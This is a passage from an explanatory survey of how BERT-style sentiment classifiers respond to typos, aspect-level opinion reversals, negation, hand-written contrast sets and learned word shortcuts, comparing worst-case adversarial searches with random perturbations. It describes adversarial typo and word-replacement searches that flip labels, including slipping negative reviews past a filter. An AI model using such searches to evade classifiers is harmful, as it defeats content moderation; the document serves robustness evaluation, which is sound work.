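Extra letters did the most damage in Pruthi and colleagues' test and the least in Sun and colleagues', where hitting the wrong key was worst. The rules of the tests probably explain the difference. Pruthi and colleagues could insert any letter anywhere inside a word, which gives the search about 200 options for "beautiful". Sun and colleagues restricted letters to likely keyboard slips and allowed extra letters at the end, as in "applee", where the tokenizer can keep "apple" and add a fragment. Li and colleagues found that a word kept its sentiment 91% of the time when extra fragments were at the end, compared with 74% when they were in the middle.

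### Which typos people notice

Sun and colleagues also asked ten people to look for typos in 100 of the altered sentences, allowing three seconds per sentence. The table gives the average number of sentences in which they spotted a typo.

| Typos per sentence | Word with the largest gradient | Random word | Word with the smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
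| 5 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

People missed at least four out of five single typos, wherever they were. When sentences had more typos, people were least likely to notice the ones that hurt BERT most. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the least influential words are often very common ones, such as "it" and "the", whose correct form is so familiar that a mistake stands out. One of their examples begins "ut's a charming", an obvious typo that left BERT's label unchanged.

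The gap for a single typo is only about four sentences in 100, so the evidence for one-word changes is weak. The larger gap at five typos may be partly due to the program, which ran out of influential words it hadn't already misspelled and may have put several typos in the same word. Spotting a typo is also a different task from understanding the sentence. People who overlook "inspird" have presumably read it as "inspire", so the label should stay the same.

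### Typos without a search

To measure the average case, Kumar and colleagues replaced a random share of the letters in each text with neighbouring letters on the keyboard. They scored BERT by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the fraction of texts it labels positive that are positive with the fraction of positive texts it finds.

If a share k of letters is wrong, a word of L letters has at least one typo with probability 1 − (1 − k)^L. For a five-letter word and k = 5%, that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

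| Letters replaced | Five-letter words with a typo | F1 on SST-2 | F1 on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that random typos are enough to cause a substantial drop, which is true for the amounts they tested, but even their lowest level, 2.5% of letters, is more than a one-word change. A 20-word sentence has roughly 100 letters, so it would get two or three typos at that level, and the score on SST-2 fell by three points. A 215-word IMDB review would get about 27 typos, and the score there fell by eight points. The drop per typo was therefore several times smaller in the long reviews, as one would expect if long reviews repeat their opinions.

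Kumar and colleagues added the typos before dividing the data into training and test sets, so BERT also learned from misspelled text. This could have helped it cope with typos or made the training less effective, and the published scores can't separate the two effects.

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, trained BERT on clean text and put at most one random typo in each SST test sentence, which should be the cleanest average-case test. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 75.5% and 78.3%, depending on the kind of typo, and to 62.0% with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list. Participants in a user study judged that 94% of a mixed sample of altered texts, most of them with typos, kept their meaning.

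These drops are hard to believe. They are more than twice the 6.8 points that Sun and colleagues got for random words, even though their program tried several typos per word. Averaged over all kinds of letter changes, BERT lost 17.4 points with one change per sentence and 21.3 with up to four. If one random typo did that much damage, up to three more should have added far more than 4 points. In Sun and colleagues' test, the loss from random typos nearly quadrupled between one typo and four. Something other than the typos, perhaps the way the altered sentences were prepared, may have caused much of the first drop. The paper also describes the SST reviews as having five labels, while 92.2% is typical of tests with two.

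More recent work points to smaller effects. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned BERT on 24,000 clean SST-2 examples and tested it on simulated typing mistakes at rates of up to 40%. At the highest rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy. In another experiment in the paper, BERT scored 92.3% on clean SST-2 text, and a relative loss of 20.4% from that score would be about 19 points, leaving roughly 73%. If the rate counts words, 40% means eight typos in a 20-word sentence. Sun and colleagues' BERT fell to 47.1% after eight typos in random words, which is another sign that their random test included a search.

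Tang and colleagues also provide evidence for the fragment explanation. At the 40% rate, typos made BERT's input 29.8% longer, because misspelled words break into more tokens. PIXEL, a model that processes an image of the text and has no tokenizer, lost only 3.5% of its clean accuracy. However, PIXEL was less accurate than BERT on clean text, and the two models also differ in design and training. In long reviews, the extra tokens could also do harm by pushing the final words past the input limit.

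A single random typo can have almost no effect. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, found that 98.5% of a DistilBERT classifier's labels on about 200 short reviews stayed the same after typos.

Software generated all of these typos. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that artificial misspellings usually harm language models somewhat more than real ones. In one study they cover, people retyped questions without being able to correct their mistakes, and the resulting typos lowered the scores of question-answering models slightly less than simulated typos did. Researchers seldom use real typos because they are hard to collect. The survey's evidence comes mainly from translation, question answering and topic classification, so it is indirect for sentiment, but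 it suggests that the average-case figures above are too high.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In a worst-case test, one typo can flip about half of BERT's correct labels, while in an average-case test, one typo flips between 1% and 2%. These results can both be right because a full search for typos succeeds on every sentence where at least one possible typo flips the label. A random typo flips labels at a rate equal to the share of a sentence's possible typos that flip its label, averaged over all sentences.

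Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow many typos. A 20-word sentence might have ten words long enough to edit, and a seven-letter word has about 190 possible one-letter edits, which makes about 1,900 for the sentence. Suppose that no typo flips the label in half of all sentences, and that 3% of typos (57 of the 1,900) flip it in the other half. A search would then flip 50% of the sentences, and a random typo would flip 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to both published results. Attack success rate and ρ differ in the same way for whole-word changes.

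The tests also differ in which words they misspell. Pruthi and colleagues skipped very common and very short words, which make up a large part of any sentence and seldom carry an opinion. Random typos often fall on these words, and Sun and colleagues' results for words with the smallest gradient show that such typos have little effect.

The worst-case figures apply when someone who can see the classifier's output tries typos until one gets a negative review past a filter. They are far too high as an estimate of how many ordinary reviews a company is mislabelling.

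People make more mistakes in longer texts, so one random typo per text is not quite the right test for the company either. If a customer misspells one word in 50, a Yelp review of average length contains three typos. The IMDB scores from Kumar and colleagues suggest that each additional typo in a long review does little harm.

### Typos in product and restaurant reviews

Nobody appears to have published a one-typo test of BERT on Yelp or Amazon reviews. An early test on such reviews used DeepWordBug, a 2018 program that alters letters in the most important words, against the networks in use before BERT. Sperduti and Moreo's survey describes a 2019 study that tested BERT on customer reviews and other texts and found that misspellings did significantly more harm than adding or removing whole words.

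The closest result for Amazon reviews is from *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024), which tested ChatGPT rather than a BERT-based classifier on reviews with typos in at most one word. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 76.4% on Amazon reviews and from 80.7% to 61.3% on SST. OpenAI has replaced that version of ChatGPT several times since, and a chat model that follows an instruction may react to typos differently from a fine-tuned classifier. The Amazon reviews were probably longer than the SST texts, so the smaller drop on Amazon would fit the pattern that typos reduce accuracy less on longer texts.

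The SST results probably overstate the problem for a BERT classifier fine-tuned on Yelp or Amazon reviews. SST sentences come from published film critics, who make few spelling mistakes, so a classifier fine-tuned on SST is trained on few misspellings. The training reviews in Yelp Polarity contain customers' typos, and a common one such as "delicous" should occur often enough, mostly in positive reviews, for BERT to learn what its fragments mean together. Training on typos didn't prevent the losses that Kumar and colleagues measured, but their typos were random, so the same misspelling seldom appeared twice. Customers' mistakes are more regular. A 2007 study cited in the survey found that people repeated particular errors in emails, text messages and call-centre logs, and that classifiers handled those errors better than artificial typos.

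## Reversing an opinion with one word

A classifier can also underreact, keeping its label after an edit reverses the opinion. Underreaction is harder than overreaction to test with a one-word change, because one word seldom reverses a whole review. Changing "tasty" to "bland" in a long favourable review usually leaves it favourable overall, so "positive" is still the right label. Researchers therefore test reversals on single sentences, or on the opinion about one aspect, such as the food.

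### Two opinions in one sentence

In aspect-level classification, the classifier labels each aspect of a sentence separately. "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" has two aspects, the burgers and the fries, and both are positive. In "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", the burgers are negative and the fries positive, so no single label fits the sentence. The SemEval 2014 restaurant and laptop sets are labeled this way and also have a neutral label. Each test item pairs a sentence with one of its aspects, called the target, so a sentence with two aspects provides two items.

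For this task, BERT receives the sentence, a separator and then the target, here "burgers". The start marker's vector draws on every token, so it depends on the target too. Because "burgers" appears twice, self-attention gives it extra weight, as Yang, Zeng and Li (2021) explain in *Modeling Aspect Sentiment Coherency via Local Sentiment Aggregation*. To label the opinion of the fries, the program runs the sentence again with "fries" after the separator.

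One edit can therefore reverse the opinion about one aspect without changing the opinion about another. Changing "crispy" to "soggy" should flip the label for the fries but not for the burgers. A classifier can fail by missing the change or by applying it to the wrong aspect.

The standard test sets rarely expose either failure. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* that all the aspects in a sentence share one sentiment in 79.6% of the restaurant test items and 83.9% of the laptop items, including sentences with only one aspect. A classifier could ignore the target, label the overall tone of the sentence, and still get all of these items right.

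Only 122 of the 1,120 restaurant items have a target whose sentiment differs from that of every other aspect. The best classifier in the study was BERT-PT, a version of BERT with extra training on Yelp and Amazon laptop reviews before fine-tuning. It labelled 86.70% of all the restaurant items correctly, but only 63.93% of these 122. Its accuracy was 78.53% on the whole laptop test and 59.32% on the 59 laptop items of the same kind.

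With 122 items, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so chance doesn't explain a fall of 23 points. Clumsy editing doesn't either, because customers wrote these sentences and nobody altered them. But the items may be harder because a neutral aspect next to a positive one also counts as a difference, and neutral opinions are generally the hardest for classifiers to label.

### Three ways to edit the burgers

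Xing and colleagues wanted more such items, so they built ARTS, the Aspect Robustness Test Set, with a program that edits the existing ones. The program makes up to three new versions of each item, shown here with "burgers" as the target.

| Version | Sentence | Correct label for the burgers | Restaurant items | Laptop items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | positive | 1,120 | 638 |
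| Target reversed | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | negative | 846 | 466 |
| Other aspects reversed | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | positive | 444 | 135 |
| Opposite opinions added | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive | 1,120 | 638 |

To reverse an opinion, the program looks up antonyms of the opinion word in WordNet and keeps those with the same part of speech. If it finds none, it adds a negation, changing "The menu changes seasonally" to "The menu does not change seasonally". It then adjusts the conjunctions, because a sentence like "The food is good, and the decor is nasty" sounds odd.

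When the program reverses the other aspects, it also exaggerates any whose sentiment was already opposite to the target's. "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor" becomes "It has great food but an unreasonable price, and the service is extremely poor". To add opinions, it collects short phrases from the whole dataset, such as "service is severely slow", and adds one to three of them to the end of the sentence.

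Few of these edits change only one word. "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" differs from the original in two words, because "and" also became "but". Adding opinions always takes several words. One-word edits are most likely when the opinion of the target is reversed in a sentence with a single aspect, because no conjunction has to change. There are 263 such sentences among the 846 restaurant reversals and 224 among the 466 laptop reversals. Some of these still need more than one change. For example, "It's light and easy to transport" becomes "It's heavy and difficult to transport".

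Xing and colleagues give no separate score for the one-word edits. The extra changes could make the test easier, since "but" hints that the two opinions differ. A strict one-word edit would produce "Terrible burgers, and crispy fries", which lacks that hint, but few customers would write it.

The labels in ARTS are more reliable than those in most of the word-swapping tests because two native speakers checked every new sentence. They accepted over 92% as fluent and 94% to 95% as having the intended sentiment, then corrected the rest by hand. The most common mistake was a wrong antonym, as when the program changed a laptop's weight from "light" to "dark". The speakers knew the intended sentiment of each sentence, so the acceptance rates may be slightly high.

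### An all-or-nothing score

Xing and colleagues measure performance on ARTS with the Aspect Robustness Score. An item counts as correct only if the classifier labels the original and all of its edited versions correctly:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ

where n is the number of original items, and cᵢ is 1 if every version of item i is right and 0 otherwise. A classifier that gets the original burger sentence and two of its three edited versions right has an ordinary accuracy of 75% on those four sentences, but the item adds nothing to its score.

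The score can't be higher than the accuracy on the original items, and it drops with every item where the classifier labels the original correctly but an edited version incorrectly. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of labelling any version correctly and its mistakes are independent. Its accuracy is 90% on both the original and the edited sentences, but its score for items with four versions is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A gap between original accuracy and this score therefore doesn't prove that the edited sentences are harder. Accuracy on each type of edit is better evidence of whether they are.

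### BERT's results on ARTS

The table covers three BERT classifiers. Sentence-only BERT labels the sentence without receiving the target. Xing and colleagues included it to see how well a classifier would do without using aspects. In the last three columns, the figure before the arrow is the accuracy on the original versions of the same items.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | All-or-nothing score | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opinions added |
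|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restaurants** | | | | | |
| BERT | 83.0% | 54.8% | 90.1 → 63.0% | 91.4 → 83.3% | 83.0 → 79.2% |
| BERT-PT | 86.7% | 59.3% | 92.2 → 72.8% | 92.6 → 81.8% | 86.7 → 80.3% |
| Sentence-only BERT | 80.6% | 10.9% | 89.6 → 44.8% | 89.9 → 57.2% | 80.6 → 30.9% |
| **Laptops** | | | | | |
| BERT | 77.6% | 50.9% | 83.1 → 65.0% | 93.3 → 71.9% | 77.6 → 71.0% |
| BERT-PT | 78.5% | 53.3% | 82.4 → 60.1% | 93.3 → 83.7% | 78.5 → 75.7% |
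| Sentence-only BERT | 73.0% | 17.4% | 78.8 → 59.4% | 88.2 → 42.2% | 73.0 → 34.6% |

On the original restaurant test, a BERT given only the sentence scored just 2.4 points below a BERT that was also given the target, so that test is a poor measure of whether a classifier can tell aspects apart. On ARTS, the sentence-only BERT scored 10.9% and the other scored 54.8%.

BERT does use the target. When the program added one to three opposite opinions to restaurant sentences, accuracy fell by 50 points for BERT given only the sentence, but by less than four for BERT given the target as well. The latter was also fairly robust when the program reversed the opinions about the other aspects, losing eight points on restaurants, though it lost 21 on laptops.

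On restaurant reviews, BERT did worst on the edits closest to a one-word reversal. It was right on only 63.0% of the 846 items in which the program had reversed the target's opinion, and wrong on 313. Those errors alone would limit its all-or-nothing score to 72%. Extra training on Yelp reviews helped on the restaurant reversals, where BERT-PT was about ten points better than BERT, but BERT-PT was five points worse on the laptop reversals.

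Some of the errors on reversed items could come from a general bias towards "positive". Of the 1,120 original restaurant items, 728 are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 65%. Most reversals turn a positive item into a negative one, and the training data also contains fewer negative opinions. A classifier that is weaker on negative items would therefore lose accuracy here even if it handled the edited sentences as well as other negative ones. Xing and colleagues don't report separate scores for positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive reversals, which would help to settle this.

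Sentence-only BERT had the largest reported drop, 69.73 points on restaurant reviews, but it could not have done well on the edited sentences without being given the target. The two classifiers that received the target dropped 25 to 28 points. Older networks without BERT did much worse, averaging under 30%.

### Scores since 2020

Classifiers have improved on the original restaurant test since 2020. In *GHI*, Du, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report 89.3% for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT with a revised attention mechanism. Their own model adds a layer to DeBERTa that links each aspect to the words likely to describe it. It averaged 90.3% over five training runs and scored 91.0% in their main comparison. On the restaurant part of ARTS, they report 75.0% for plain DeBERTa and 81.1% for their model.

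These figures are much higher than BERT's 54.8%, but they are apparently a different kind of score. Du and colleagues report ordinary accuracy, which counts every sentence separately, while the 54.8% is an all-or-nothing score. The 2020 results can be converted to ordinary accuracy. BERT's percentages in the table above correspond to correct answers on 930 originals, 533 items with the target reversed, 370 with the other aspects reversed and 887 with opinions added, which makes 2,720 correct out of 3,530, or 77.1%.

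| Classifier | Year of the study | Original restaurant test | Restaurant ARTS, ordinary accuracy | Laptop ARTS, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2020 | 83.0% | 77.1% (converted) | 71.8% (converted) |
| BERT-PT | 2020 | 86.7% | 80.7% (converted) | 73.4% (converted) |
| DeBERTa | 2026 | 89.3% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Du and colleagues' model | 2026 | 90.3–91.0% | 81.1% | 76.1% |

By this measure, plain DeBERTa did no better on ARTS than BERT six years earlier, although it was six points better on the original test. The specialised model was level with BERT-PT on restaurants and about three points ahead on laptops. If the newer scores cover only the edited sentences, the converted restaurant figures would be 74.3% for BERT and 77.9% for BERT-PT. DeBERTa would then be level with BERT, and the specialised model three points ahead of BERT-PT. Either way, most of the progress on the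 original test hasn't carried over to the edited sentences.

Du and colleagues copied the DeBERTa figure for ARTS from a 2024 version of Yang and colleagues' paper, so the two 2026 rows don't come from one controlled experiment. A model in that 2024 paper scored 81.6% on restaurant ARTS, slightly higher than Du and colleagues' 81.1%.

That result is surprising at first, because Yang and colleagues designed their models around their finding that neighbouring aspects tend to share a sentiment, and ARTS breaks that pattern. In the SemEval restaurant data, about 72% of aspects belong to a run of two or more with the same label. The models combine what the classifier has computed for the target with what it has computed for the aspects on either side. This helps when a customer writes "Not only was the food outstanding, but also the coffee and juice!" and never describes the juice directly. Using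 the neighbours should hurt when they disagree, but Yang and colleagues say the model learns how much weight to give them, and that this weight falls close to zero when it detects no shared sentiment. The ARTS score is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test the weights.

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen tested the same failure with new edits in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). Their program finds the phrase that expresses an opinion of the target and rewrites it, changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly", for example. It then repairs the grammar and discards versions that fail automatic checks.

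| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test | Label changed for the edited aspect | Label kept for the other aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6% | 61.3% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| DeBERTa | 87.2% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

BERT's 61.3% is close to its 63.0% and 65.0% on the reversed targets in ARTS, so two tests with different editing programs suggest that BERT misses more than a third of these reversals. However, Rafiuddin and colleagues used an aspect-level classifier to check whether each edit had reversed the target's sentiment, and that classifier may share the weaknesses of the ones under test. They leave human checks to future work.

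They also show why one-word reversals are hard to make. Replacing "nice" in "The trackpad is nice and smooth" gives "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which both praises and criticises the trackpad, so a classifier that still predicts "positive" isn't clearly wrong. When they only swapped in words of opposite sentiment, 46.7% of the sentences left after filtering contained such conflicting opinions, compared with 4.6% for their full method. Some apparent classifier failures in any test built on single antonym swaps are therefore caused by contradictory test sentences.

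### Adding "not"

Inserting "not" is the simplest way to reverse an opinion without using an antonym. Karanam and Bhargav, who found that typos seldom changed DistilBERT's labels, tested negation on the same reviews. They used metamorphic testing, which requires a rule for how an edit should affect the output but not the correct label for each text.

| Edit | Example | Expected result | Share of about 200 reviews with that result |
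|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym from a list | "good" to "great" | label stays | 100% |
| Typo | "service" to "servce" | label stays | 98.5% |
| Changed word order | "I really liked this movie" to "This movie I really liked" | label stays | 96.5% |
| Negation | "was good" to "was not good" | label flips | 28.5% |

Karanam and Bhargav conclude that the classifier relies heavily on words such as "good" and gives too little weight to "not". If the figures are right, it underreacts to more than two-thirds of negations.

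With only 200 reviews, the 28.5% flip rate (57 flips) has a margin of error of about six points either way. The perfect score for synonyms is also uncertain, because a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% could still produce no failures in a sample that size.

The synonym list matters more. Karanam and Bhargav chose the word pairs by hand, and a swap like "good" for "great" is among the least likely to change a prediction. TextFooler searches for the most harmful swap, so the 100% result doesn't contradict its high success rates. A review that contains none of the listed words also stays unchanged, and Karanam and Bhargav don't report how many reviews contained one. The classifier's confidence changed by an average of only 0.0011 after the synonym edits, which would make sense if many reviews had stayed the same.

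The 28.5% for negation depends on templates that insert "not" at a fixed kind of position, with no check on whether the result makes sense. One review became "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". A reader would probably still take that as a complaint, so the label should stay negative, but DistilBERT switched it to positive. This flip counts as a success under the testing rule, but Karanam and Bhargav list it and a similar flip among the classifier's failures, so it is unclear what the 28.5% measures.

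Their main example has a similar problem. When "The movie was good and entertaining" becomes "The movie was not good and entertaining", the classifier often still predicts "positive". Most readers would probably take the new sentence as criticism, but it can also mean that the film was entertaining without being good. No readers labelled the edited reviews, so the number of real errors is unknown. The test is good evidence that DistilBERT sometimes ignores negation, but 71.5% probably overestimates how often it does so in sentences people would write.

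Other evidence also suggests that BERT-family classifiers handle ordinary negation better than that. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a comparison of review classifiers, measured how much explicit handling of negation improved their F1. Older methods gained 3.2 to 4.1 points, while BERT-type models gained only 1 to 2. Either the BERT-type models had already learned most of what the extra step adds, or few test reviews depended on negation. All the models still had trouble with double negatives, such as "not without its advantage", which they often labelled negative although it is mild praise. Here "not" makes the phrase favourable, so a classifier that treats every "not" as a bad sign would get it wrong.

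*Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification* (2020) describes challenge sets of restaurant and laptop sentences that contain negation. Models trained on the ordinary SemEval data scored an average of 24 points lower on them. The models also had to find the aspect in each sentence, so part of the drop may come from missed aspects rather than misread opinions. Models with pre-trained language representations scored almost ten points higher on the negated sentences than models with fixed word vectors, which suggests that pre-training like BERT's helps with negation.

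### Film reviews rewritten by hand

Programs that automatically reverse opinions leave behind conflicting adjectives and misplaced negations. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* by having language researchers do the editing. A contrast set consists of an original test example and one or more slightly altered versions, usually with a different correct label. The editors did not see any classifier's output, so that their changes wouldn't target one model's mistakes.

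Three people spent about 70 hours rewriting IMDB film reviews to reverse the opinion while keeping the text coherent. In one review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick by the end" to "quite happy by the end". Those two word changes were enough, but most of the published examples needed more. In another review, they changed "the greatest film I saw in 2002" to "the most horrendous film" and made further changes in nearly every sentence.

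| | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Human readers | 94.3% | 93.9% | not given |

The human readers, who had not written the edits they judged, did equally well on the original and rewritten reviews. Since the rewritten reviews were no harder for people, BERT's loss of 9.6 points is a real weakness in the model.

The last column, which Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency, is an all-or-nothing score like the one for ARTS. With two labels, it also shows how often BERT failed to change its prediction. The two versions of a review have opposite correct labels, so if BERT gets exactly one of them right, it must have given both the same label. If it gets neither right, it changed its label but in the wrong direction. The shares are linked by

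both right = (original accuracy + rewritten accuracy − 1) + both wrong

If BERT never got both versions of a review wrong, its accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% on the two versions would mean it got both right in 78.0% of pairs (0.938 + 0.842 − 1). The published figure is 77.8%, so BERT got both versions wrong in almost no cases. It gave both versions the same label in about 22% of pairs and changed its label correctly in about 78%.

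DistilBERT followed only 28.5% of the template negations, but differences between the two tests could explain most of the gap. For the contrast sets, researchers wrote clear reversals and usually changed several opinion words at once, which gave BERT more evidence that the opinion had changed. A single "not" gives a classifier much less evidence, especially if a positive word such as "entertaining" is still in the sentence. The contrast sets therefore can't establish how often BERT would follow a one-word reversal. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because the editors try only a few of the possible changes to each review.

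## What the flips show about learned shortcuts

Researchers often blame shortcuts when a classifier changes its label after an edit that preserves the sentiment, or keeps its label after an edit that reverses the sentiment. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make the label true. If most reviews of Cuisinart pans are favourable, the word "Cuisinart" predicts a positive label, although a customer can hate a Cuisinart pan. A classifier that learned this pattern might change its label when somebody replaces "Cuisinart" with "Pyrex". It might also keep labelling a review positive after somebody has turned the praise into complaints.

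A flip alone doesn't prove that any of this happened. The argument from flips to shortcuts has four premises:

1. The prediction depends on a few words of the review.
2. Those words occur more often with one label than with the other in the training reviews.
3. Those words are not what makes the label true.
4. If the pattern in the training reviews were different, the classifier would behave differently.

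One-word changes directly test only the first premise. Evidence for the other premises has to come from word counts, human judgement and experiments that alter the training data.

### How much depends on a few words

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, looked for the smallest set of word replacements that would change a classifier's label. Their program, CLOSS, uses the classifier's weights to adjust a review's vectors in the direction that changes the output. A language model then turns the adjusted vectors into 30 candidate words for each position. CLOSS estimates each candidate's Shapley value, which is the average difference the replacement makes when combined with random sets of other replacements. It then searches combinations of the best candidates until the label changes or it has replaced 15% of the tokens.

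Pope and Fern ran CLOSS on 1,000 IMDB reviews of at most 100 words, with an average of 57. BERT labelled 97.4% of them correctly. The search failed to flip BERT's label on 4.1% of the reviews. Successful flips changed an average of 2.8% of the tokens, or about two per review.

When CLOSS changed "one of the best Columbo episodes ever" to "one of the worst" in a review, BERT's label went from positive to negative, even though the review still called the plot "ingenious" and the supporting actors "excellent". Pope and Fern often saw CLOSS change a label by replacing one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the old label. They suggest that a few sentiment words may trigger the prediction while the classifier ignores most of the text.

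The *Columbo* flip is good evidence for the first premise, but it may not be an error. The changed word is in the sentence that gives the reviewer's overall verdict, and some readers would give that sentence more weight than the praise around it. Pope and Fern asked people to rank the edited texts by grammar but didn't ask them to label sentiment, so the number of errors among the flips is unknown. A clearer case is a short review that calls a film "fantastic" twice, which the classifier switched to negative when the program fused "this underrated" into the non-word "thisecrated".

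The search also can't show that a classifier ignores most of the text. Suppose, as a simplification, that each word contributes a fixed amount to the margin. If "best" adds 2, "worst" subtracts 2 and all the other words together add 1, replacing "best" with "worst" takes the margin from 3 to −1. The prediction flips even though the other words still add 1 to the margin.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested how much BERT depends on particular words when the opinion stays the same. They had a language model propose simple patterns, such as "the review contains 'superb', 'excellent' or 'wonderful'", and kept those linked to one label in the training data. Another model rewrote texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a third model checked the result. They then measured how far BERT's probability for the linked label fell.

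They first used this method on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and removing one lowered the probability by about 7 to 15 percentage points. For sentiment, none of the five patterns they could test on SST-2 had a significant effect, and neither did any of the eight on IMDB. Removing a pattern lowered the probability by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

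The two studies are compatible. CLOSS replaces praise with criticism, while the rewriting in UNMASK replaces praise with other praise. Together they suggest that BERT depends heavily on the opinion words in a review but not on any particular one of them. A classifier with 92% accuracy on IMDB can hardly be ignoring words like "excellent", so it is hard to accept Ravuru and Srivastava's description of the patterns as correlations that the models have learned to ignore. Their average shift of under one point could also hide large shifts in a few reviews, which are what a worst-case search looks for. They tested only patterns made of sentiment words, so their results don't show how the models respond to brands, dishes or actors.

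### Counting words and labels

The second premise can be checked by counting. In a balanced sample of IMDB reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found that 17.9% of the positive reviews contained "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and that 82% of the reviews with one of these words were positive. At those rates, out of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, 179 positive ones would contain one of the words. Since 179 is 82% of 218, about 39 negative reviews would too.

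A word can lean towards one label by chance, especially if it is rare. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test for this (Gardner also led the work on contrast sets). For two equally common labels, they compute

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs and p is the share of those occurrences with the label in question. The result is the number of standard errors between p and an even split. With thousands of words to test, some will reach a high z by luck, so Gardner and colleagues divide their 1% significance level by the size of the vocabulary. For the 28,000 words in their data, z has to be above roughly 5. The last three rows of the table are invented.

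| Word | Reviews with the word | Positive | Share positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" | 218 | 179 | 82% | 9.4 |
| "pizza" | 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% | 8.0 |
| "Cuisinart" | 60 | 51 | 85% | 5.4 |
| "sashimi" | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.9 |

"Pizza" passes the test with only a slight lean toward one label because it is common, while "sashimi" is rarer and fails despite a strong lean. Solving the formula for p gives the smallest share the test can detect, 0.5 + z / (2√n). With z at 5, that is 75% for a word that occurs 100 times and 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times. Yelp Polarity has 560,000 training reviews, so many of its common words probably pass.

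Collecting more reviews doesn't remove such correlations, as Gardner and colleagues show with a simple model. Suppose a word is equally common with both labels in an ideal set of texts, but whoever collects the data discards a share r of the negative texts that contain it. For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

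This doesn't depend on the number of texts. The 82% for "excellent" and the words grouped with it corresponds to r = 0.78, as if 78% of the negative reviews containing these words had been discarded. Gardner and colleagues use the model only to describe the outcome. Nobody discards reviews this way, and the imbalance arises because unhappy customers use words like "wonderful" less often.

They also checked whether models absorb these leanings. They gave language models single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the high-z words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-z words did. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. This is indirect evidence that a fine-tuned sentiment classifier does the same, because neither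 dataset is about sentiment and a one-word input is very unlike a review.

### Why word counts mislead

The number of positive words in a review is a poor guide to its opinion. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted positive and negative words in reviews of restaurants (Yelp), films (IMDB and SST), hotels, scientific papers and five categories of Amazon products. They used standard word lists and up to 5,000 reviews per label from each source. Negative reviews contained more positive words than negative words in every dataset, although the difference wasn't statistically significant on SST.

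Many complaints contain more positive words than negative ones, so a program that only compared the two counts would call them favourable. One Yelp review quoted by Aithal and Tan says that the food was "ok", that the customer was "excited to try this place" and that the service was "not great". Phrases like "not great" explain only some of the surplus of positive words. Negative Yelp reviews had 0.389 positive words per sentence, and about 9% of these (0.033 per sentence) directly followed a negation. The average over all the datasets was 11%.

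Aithal and Tan then fine-tuned BERT on whole reviews, reaching 97.5% accuracy on Yelp and 95% to 96% on the Amazon categories, and had it label single sentences. In negative reviews, it labelled 65.2% of the sentences containing a positive word as negative. Something other than the presence of a positive word must have decided those labels, which counts against the simplest version of the shortcut argument, that BERT only counts positive words.

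BERT may still rely on subtler shortcuts. Positive words are more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, so a classifier can learn from that difference without taking much account of context. Negation is another possible example. Among sentences containing a negation, BERT labelled 88.6% of those from negative reviews as negative, compared with 44.7% of those from positive reviews. Many of these labels will be right, since "I will not return" is a complaint. But no human readers labelled the sentences, so the figures can't show how often BERT treated "not" itself as a sign of negative sentiment.

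### Telling a fair cue from a shortcut

In the table of counts, "Cuisinart" looks as informative as "excellent". Distinguishing them requires a judgement about what the words mean, and researchers disagree about which words count as shortcuts.

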